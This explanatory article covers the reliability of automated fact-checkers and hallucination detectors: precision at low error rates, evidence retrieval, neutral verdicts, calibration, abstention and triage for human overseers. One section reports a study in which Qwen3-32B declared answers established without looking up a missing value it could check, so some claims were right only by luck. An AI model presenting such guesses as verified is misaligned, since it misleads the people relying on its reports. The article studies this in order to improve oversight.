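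precision of an alarm = π꜀*q*꜀ / (πₛ*q*ₛ + πₙ*q*ₙ + π꜀*q*꜀)

In the example, this is 0.02 × 0.70 / (0.90 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.70), or 0.014 / 0.049.

Even if the checker caught all 20 contradictions, precision would rise only to 36 percent. For half the alarms to be correct with everything else unchanged, the checker would have to mistake fewer than 0.7 percent of supported claims for contradicted ones. Precision also depends heavily on the mix of claims in the text. If 600 of the claims were supported, 200 unsupported and 200 contradicted, 79 percent of the same checker's alarms would be correct. A precision figure from a benchmark full of errors is therefore a poor guide to precision on text with few errors.

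Tests of citation checkers show the same effect. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 tools on reference-list entries, some real and some fabricated or altered. The tools checked bibliographic details, not whether a cited paper supports a claim, but the same arithmetic applies. If 2 percent of entries are false, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, about 16 percent of the alarms from the most precise tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be correct. It caught 47.6 percent of the false entries and wrongly flagged 5.0 percent of the real ones. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6 percent of the false entries but wrongly flagged 15.4 percent of the real ones, so about 11 percent of its alarms would be correct.

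### How the search affects the verdict

An "unsupported" verdict applies only to the evidence the checker read, so a different search can change it. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checked summaries of hospital stays against patients' electronic health records. The system retrieves the facts most relevant to each claim from the record, and a Llama model chooses one of three labels. "Not Supported" covers contradicted and partly supported claims, and "Not Addressed" covers claims that the record doesn't mention. In one set of tests on summaries written by a language model, the system agreed with doctors on 70.9 percent of claims when it retrieved 5 facts and 88.8 percent when it retrieved 50.

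Even the order of the evidence can affect the verdict. One claim was that a patient's altered mental state came from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The system retrieved seven facts, including a nurse's note that the patient had taken Ambien and notes in which doctors attributed the altered state to an infection. The verdict was "Not Supported" when the facts were sorted by relevance, but "Supported" when the same facts were dated and sorted by time.

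A checker can also mistake a failed search for evidence of an error. Kim and colleagues let some models look up each reference in several databases. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.7 percent of real references without a lookup tool and 43.1 percent with one. Kim and colleagues recommend sending a reference to a person when only one database lacks it, and flagging it automatically only when every database lacks it or the details conflict.

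In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) offer the largest analysis of what neutral verdicts mean. They asked 20 language models to list what they knew about 500 subjects, and collected a Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages for each subject. A smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, then judged each statement against the ten most relevant passages and labelled 24.2 percent neutral and 11.5 percent contradicted.

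Giordano and Razniewski then analysed all 116,491 neutral and contradicted verdicts from their main experiment. Most of these (80,797) came from a reverse test, which checked whether the models had mentioned each fact in the reference material. In that test, "neutral" usually means that the model omitted the fact. The other 35,694 verdicts concerned the models' own statements. The researchers attribute the contradictions to model errors, such as a wrong birth year for the cinematographer Robbie Ryan, and the neutral verdicts to limits of the benchmark. In one neutral case, a model placed a college in Rajarhat, but the passages gave its location only as Kolkata, which includes Rajarhat.

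Two of their other tests support this explanation. They extended the search for 100 subjects and found that 20 web pages contained only 41 percent of the information found in 200 pages. They also had the judge check facts extracted from the reference material itself. The judge confirmed 91.5 percent of the facts from Wikipedia but only 56.2 percent of those from the web, mostly because the search missed the relevant passage or the extracted facts were poor.

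But gaps in the reference can't explain all the neutral verdicts. The judge labelled 8.9 percent of GPT-5.4's statements neutral, compared with 54.3 percent for Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, although both wrote about the same subjects and were checked against the same reference material. A small model is unlikely to produce many more obscure truths than a large one, so it probably invented many of those statements. An overseer therefore can't tell from a neutral verdict alone whether the model invented the statement or the reference lacked the evidence. Contradicted verdicts are better evidence of error, but some are probably false alarms, since the judge's labels matched people's on only 84 of 100 statements in a small check.

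### Unsupported claims that happen to be right

A correct claim can still be a fault if the model could have checked it and didn't. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave Qwen3-32B small tables describing five candidates, with one important value missing. Bronder instructed the model to treat a missing value as unknown, not false, and let it look up the value with one tool call. In 33 of 512 responses, Qwen declared a candidate established without looking up the value, while Gemma 4 31B looked it up every time.

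Bronder prepared two hidden values for each table, one that made the answer right and one that made it wrong. The model couldn't tell them apart, so any correct answer given without looking was luck. In a separate experiment with 64 cases, Qwen made 21 unsupported claims, and 11 were right and 10 wrong. The near-even split follows from the design and doesn't indicate how often unsupported claims are true elsewhere.

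A grader who looked only at the final answers would have passed the 11 that were correct by luck. Bronder's checking program caught all 21 without access to the correct answers. It tried every possible value for the missing entry and flagged the claim if the correct answer depended on that value. When the program then supplied the real value, Qwen corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 right ones.

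In the larger experiment, Qwen withdrew all 33 of its unsupported claims when Bronder supplied a value that ruled out its answer, but none when the tool replied without giving a value. This suggests that an overseer should respond to an unsupported claim with evidence, not just another chance to think, although the tasks were artificial and all the unsupported claims came from one model.

A model asked to write from memory isn't at fault when a benchmark's web search misses a fact, as with the reference gaps in *Beyond Questions*. But an agent that guesses a value it could have looked up, as in Bronder's result, is at fault even if the guess is correct.

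### Matching the action to the verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a checker that compares answers with formal rules extracted from a document such as a staff handbook. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* recommends a different action for each verdict. An application should serve a "valid" answer, and rewrite or block an "invalid" one. The verdict is "satisfiable" if the rules neither prove nor refute the answer. The application should then add the missing information, ask the user for it, or serve the answer with a caveat.

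For a "satisfiable" verdict, the checker also returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. Suppose the rules grant parental leave to full-time staff who have worked for more than 12 months, and a full-time employee asks about leave without saying how long they have worked there. In any scenario where the employee is ineligible, they have worked there for 12 months or less, which shows that the application should ask how long they have worked there.

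For text based on ordinary documents, sensible actions would be:

| Verdict | First action | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | use the claim and check a sample | have a person check it if an error would be costly |
| Contradicted | read the passage and correct the claim | ask a person whether the source is outdated or about something else |
| Unsupported | search for more evidence | remove the claim or mark it as unverified |
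| Conflicting evidence | compare the sources' dates and reliability | ask a person |

An overseer shouldn't let a program automatically correct claims judged contradicted unless those verdicts are rarely wrong. With the hypothetical error rates, 27 of the 49 corrections would change a supported claim.

Merging "unsupported" and "contradicted" is harmless when the overseer would do the same thing for both. A program that deletes every summary sentence the article doesn't support, for instance, doesn't need the distinction. Merging also makes the alarms more reliable. In the example, 86 of the 131 claims flagged under either label (66 percent) are faulty, compared with 29 percent of those flagged as contradicted.

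Chung and colleagues found a similar benefit. Merging "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed" into one label raised their system's agreement with doctors by 10 to 15 points on summaries written by doctors. Those summaries drew on bedside conversations and notes missing from the research dataset, so the available record didn't support many true statements. The system often labelled claims "Not Supported" when the doctors chose "Not Addressed". But Chung and colleagues kept three labels because a doctor would act differently on each. A statement that the record doesn't address may be a hallucination, or it may be new information that belongs in the record, so deleting it could remove something important.

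### Thresholds and abstention

A checker can leave its least certain cases to a person. For this to work well, its scores should be calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the claims it assigns a 0.7 probability of being faulty are faulty. In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) combined the scores of two NLI models with simple measures such as word overlap, trained a small classifier on them and calibrated its output. On HaluEval, a benchmark of real and planted hallucinations, predicted and actual rates differed by an average of 0.005 to 0.013.

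Setting aside the least certain tenth of cases raised precision from 71.2 to 79.8 percent for summaries and from 70.6 to 78.3 percent for dialogue. Precision on answers to questions was already 98.4 percent and rose to 99.8. Judging from the published F1 scores, however, recall fell from about 85 to 77 percent for summaries and from 78 to 67 percent for dialogue, so the method is worthwhile only if someone reviews the cases set aside.

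These results also depend on how common errors are. The published figures imply that half the summaries in the test were hallucinated and that the checker, before abstaining, wrongly flagged about 34 percent of the sound ones. If only 10 percent of summaries were hallucinated, the same error rates would give a precision of about 22 percent instead of 71 percent. The scores would also need recalibrating. If a score of 0.70 is calibrated for a set in which half the summaries are hallucinated, it corresponds to a probability of about 0.21 in a set in which 10 percent are, provided the hallucinated and sound summaries otherwise resemble those in the test.

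HALT-RAG gives a two-way verdict. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, the team that compared recipes for NEI examples, kept three labels and let a system answer a question only when the evidence supported the answer. A DeBERTa model first compares the answer with each retrieved passage. A simple classifier then combines the results, including signs of missing or conflicting evidence, and the system subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the probability of support:

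score = P(supported) − β × uncertainty

SURE-RAG answers only if "supported" is the most likely label and the score passes a threshold. Qiu and colleagues tested the score on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. They ranked the cases by score and measured risk, the share of accepted answers that the evidence didn't support. The table compares SURE-RAG with averaging the same DeBERTa model's verdicts over the passages.

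| Share of cases accepted, % | Risk with averaging, % | Risk with SURE-RAG, % |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25.9 | 16.4 |
| 50 | 37.8 | 36.0 |
| 70 | 53.5 | 54.6 |

SURE-RAG is clearly better at choosing the safest 30 percent of answers, but its advantage disappears as more are accepted. Part of the rise in risk is unavoidable, because the test deliberately includes many answers without enough evidence. Even among the safest 30 percent, though, about one in six answers lacked support, which is too many for an overseer who wants to publish them unread. Further calibration made the probabilities more accurate but left the risk for this group almost unchanged, at 16.7 percent.

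On its own benchmark, SURE-RAG did better than GPT-4o, with a macro-F1 of 0.895 compared with 0.728. It did worse on HaluBench, a collection of longer and more natural answers, where its F1 for finding unsafe answers was 0.334, compared with GPT-4o's 0.739. An overseer who chose SURE-RAG because of the first result would have had the weaker checker on HaluBench.

### Checks to run before relying on a checker

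An overseer should first have people label a sample of the text that the checker will judge, then use it to measure separately how often the checker wrongly marks claims as supported and how often it wrongly marks them as contradicted. In the example, the checker marks 15 percent of unsupported claims and 10 percent of contradicted claims as supported. It marks 3 percent of supported claims and 10 percent of unsupported claims as contradicted. An overseer could not work out these four rates from the overall accuracy of 92.9 percent alone.

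The sample can also correct the checker's overall count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring an LLM judge's sensitivity and specificity on examples that people have labelled as well. For the verdict "supported", sensitivity *q*₁ is the share of supported claims that the judge approves, and specificity *q*₀ is the share of other claims that it rejects. If the judge approves a share *o* of all claims, the standard correction is:

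true share supported = (*o* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The checker in the example approves 86.9 percent of claims, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.86. Correcting for both gives a share of 0.729 / 0.81, or 90 percent, which matches the true share. The correction makes the total more accurate but does not show which individual verdicts are wrong.

The correction also works badly with a weak judge, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the denominator would be 0.2, and a one-point error in the observed share would become a five-point error in the corrected share. The paper also advises against assuming that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it evaluates, because a small difference in those rates could reverse the ranking of two similar models.

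Reviewers should sample approved claims as well as flagged ones, but random sampling often misses the rarest errors. Only 2 of the 869 approved claims in the example are contradicted, so a random sample of 100 would have about a one in five chance of including at least one of them. Planting known errors takes less work. Giordano and Razniewski took 3,065 facts from Wikipedia, replaced one detail in each with the matching detail from another subject, and found that their judge accepted 2.2 percent of the altered facts. Swapped details are fairly easy to catch, so a fuller test would also plant overgeneralisations and invented details.

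The overseer should then run a claim-only control on the checker by giving it the same claims with sources that don't settle them, including both related and irrelevant passages. If the checker still calls a claim supported or contradicted, it is relying on the claim's wording or on what it learned in training. Benchmarks need a similar control. When Qiu and colleagues adapted SciFact for SURE-RAG, a baseline that used only word overlap scored 1.4 times as high as their own model, so they treated the results only as a warning.

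These tests need repeating when the prompt or the model changes. In a test on 150 references, Kim and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed a model's rate of wrongly flagging real references by 10 to 37 percentage points. The rate can also change when the user changes nothing. On a larger set, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2 percent of real references in May 2026 and 15.4 percent in September, although they accessed it through the same outside service both times.

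### Triage and final decisions

Verdicts can save a great deal of reading even when many are false alarms. A person who read all 131 flagged claims in the example would find 86 of the 100 faulty ones, while a person who read 131 claims at random would find about 13. *HalluPeer* reports a real case with 1,161 scientific peer reviews, in which experts had found 20 hallucinations. A Qwen3-32B model fine-tuned for the task narrowed the reviews to 272 candidates and kept all 20. Only about one candidate in 14 was a real hallucination, but nobody had to read the other 889 reviews. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20 with only about three false alarms. Which model is better depends on whether missing three hallucinations is worse than reading about 250 extra reviews.

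Triage works less well when a checker flags sentences that aren't factual claims. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested two existing detectors on legal chatbots. The detectors found 97 and 98 percent of the hallucinations, but only 31 and 28 percent of their alarms were correct, partly because they flagged questions, suggestions and common-sense remarks. A system that filtered these out found 81 percent of the hallucinations with a Llama model, and 55 percent of its alarms were correct. With GPT-4o mini, it found 94 percent, and a similar share of its alarms were correct.

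The case against relying on verdicts is that some approved claims are faulty. Checking a claim is worthwhile if the chance that it is faulty, multiplied by the harm an error would do, outweighs the effort of checking. In the example, one approved claim in 62 is faulty, so checking all of them makes sense if the harm from a missed error would be more than 62 times the effort of a check. That is unlikely for a claim about a restaurant's WiFi but quite likely for one about a drug dose.

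The errors that pass also tend to be subtle. Sonnet 4.6 missed about 8 percent of the false references in *HALLMARK*, and did worst on swapped author lists and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two. In medicine, people can't easily provide a reliable second opinion either. Doctors in the *VeriFact* study agreed on 88.5 percent of claims from the model-written summaries, but on only 31 to 34 percent of those that at least one doctor had labeled negative. Selecting claims this way exaggerates the disagreement, but these are the claims on which an overseer most needs help.

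A correct "supported" verdict doesn't make a claim safe to act on. Health records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text copied from one note to the next, and *VeriFact* treats all of it as true. AWS warns that its "valid" verdict covers only the parts of an answer the software managed to translate into logic. In its example, the checker might approve late homework excused by a fake doctor's note, because no rule covers whether the note is genuine. If the same verdicts are used to train the writing model, that model may learn to make the errors the checker misses.

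An overseer who has measured the error rates on similar text can use current verdicts to decide what a person should read first, but the verdicts aren't reliable enough to decide which high-stakes claims can go unread. A doctor reviewing a hospital summary should check the drugs and doses against the original notes even when every statement has passed.
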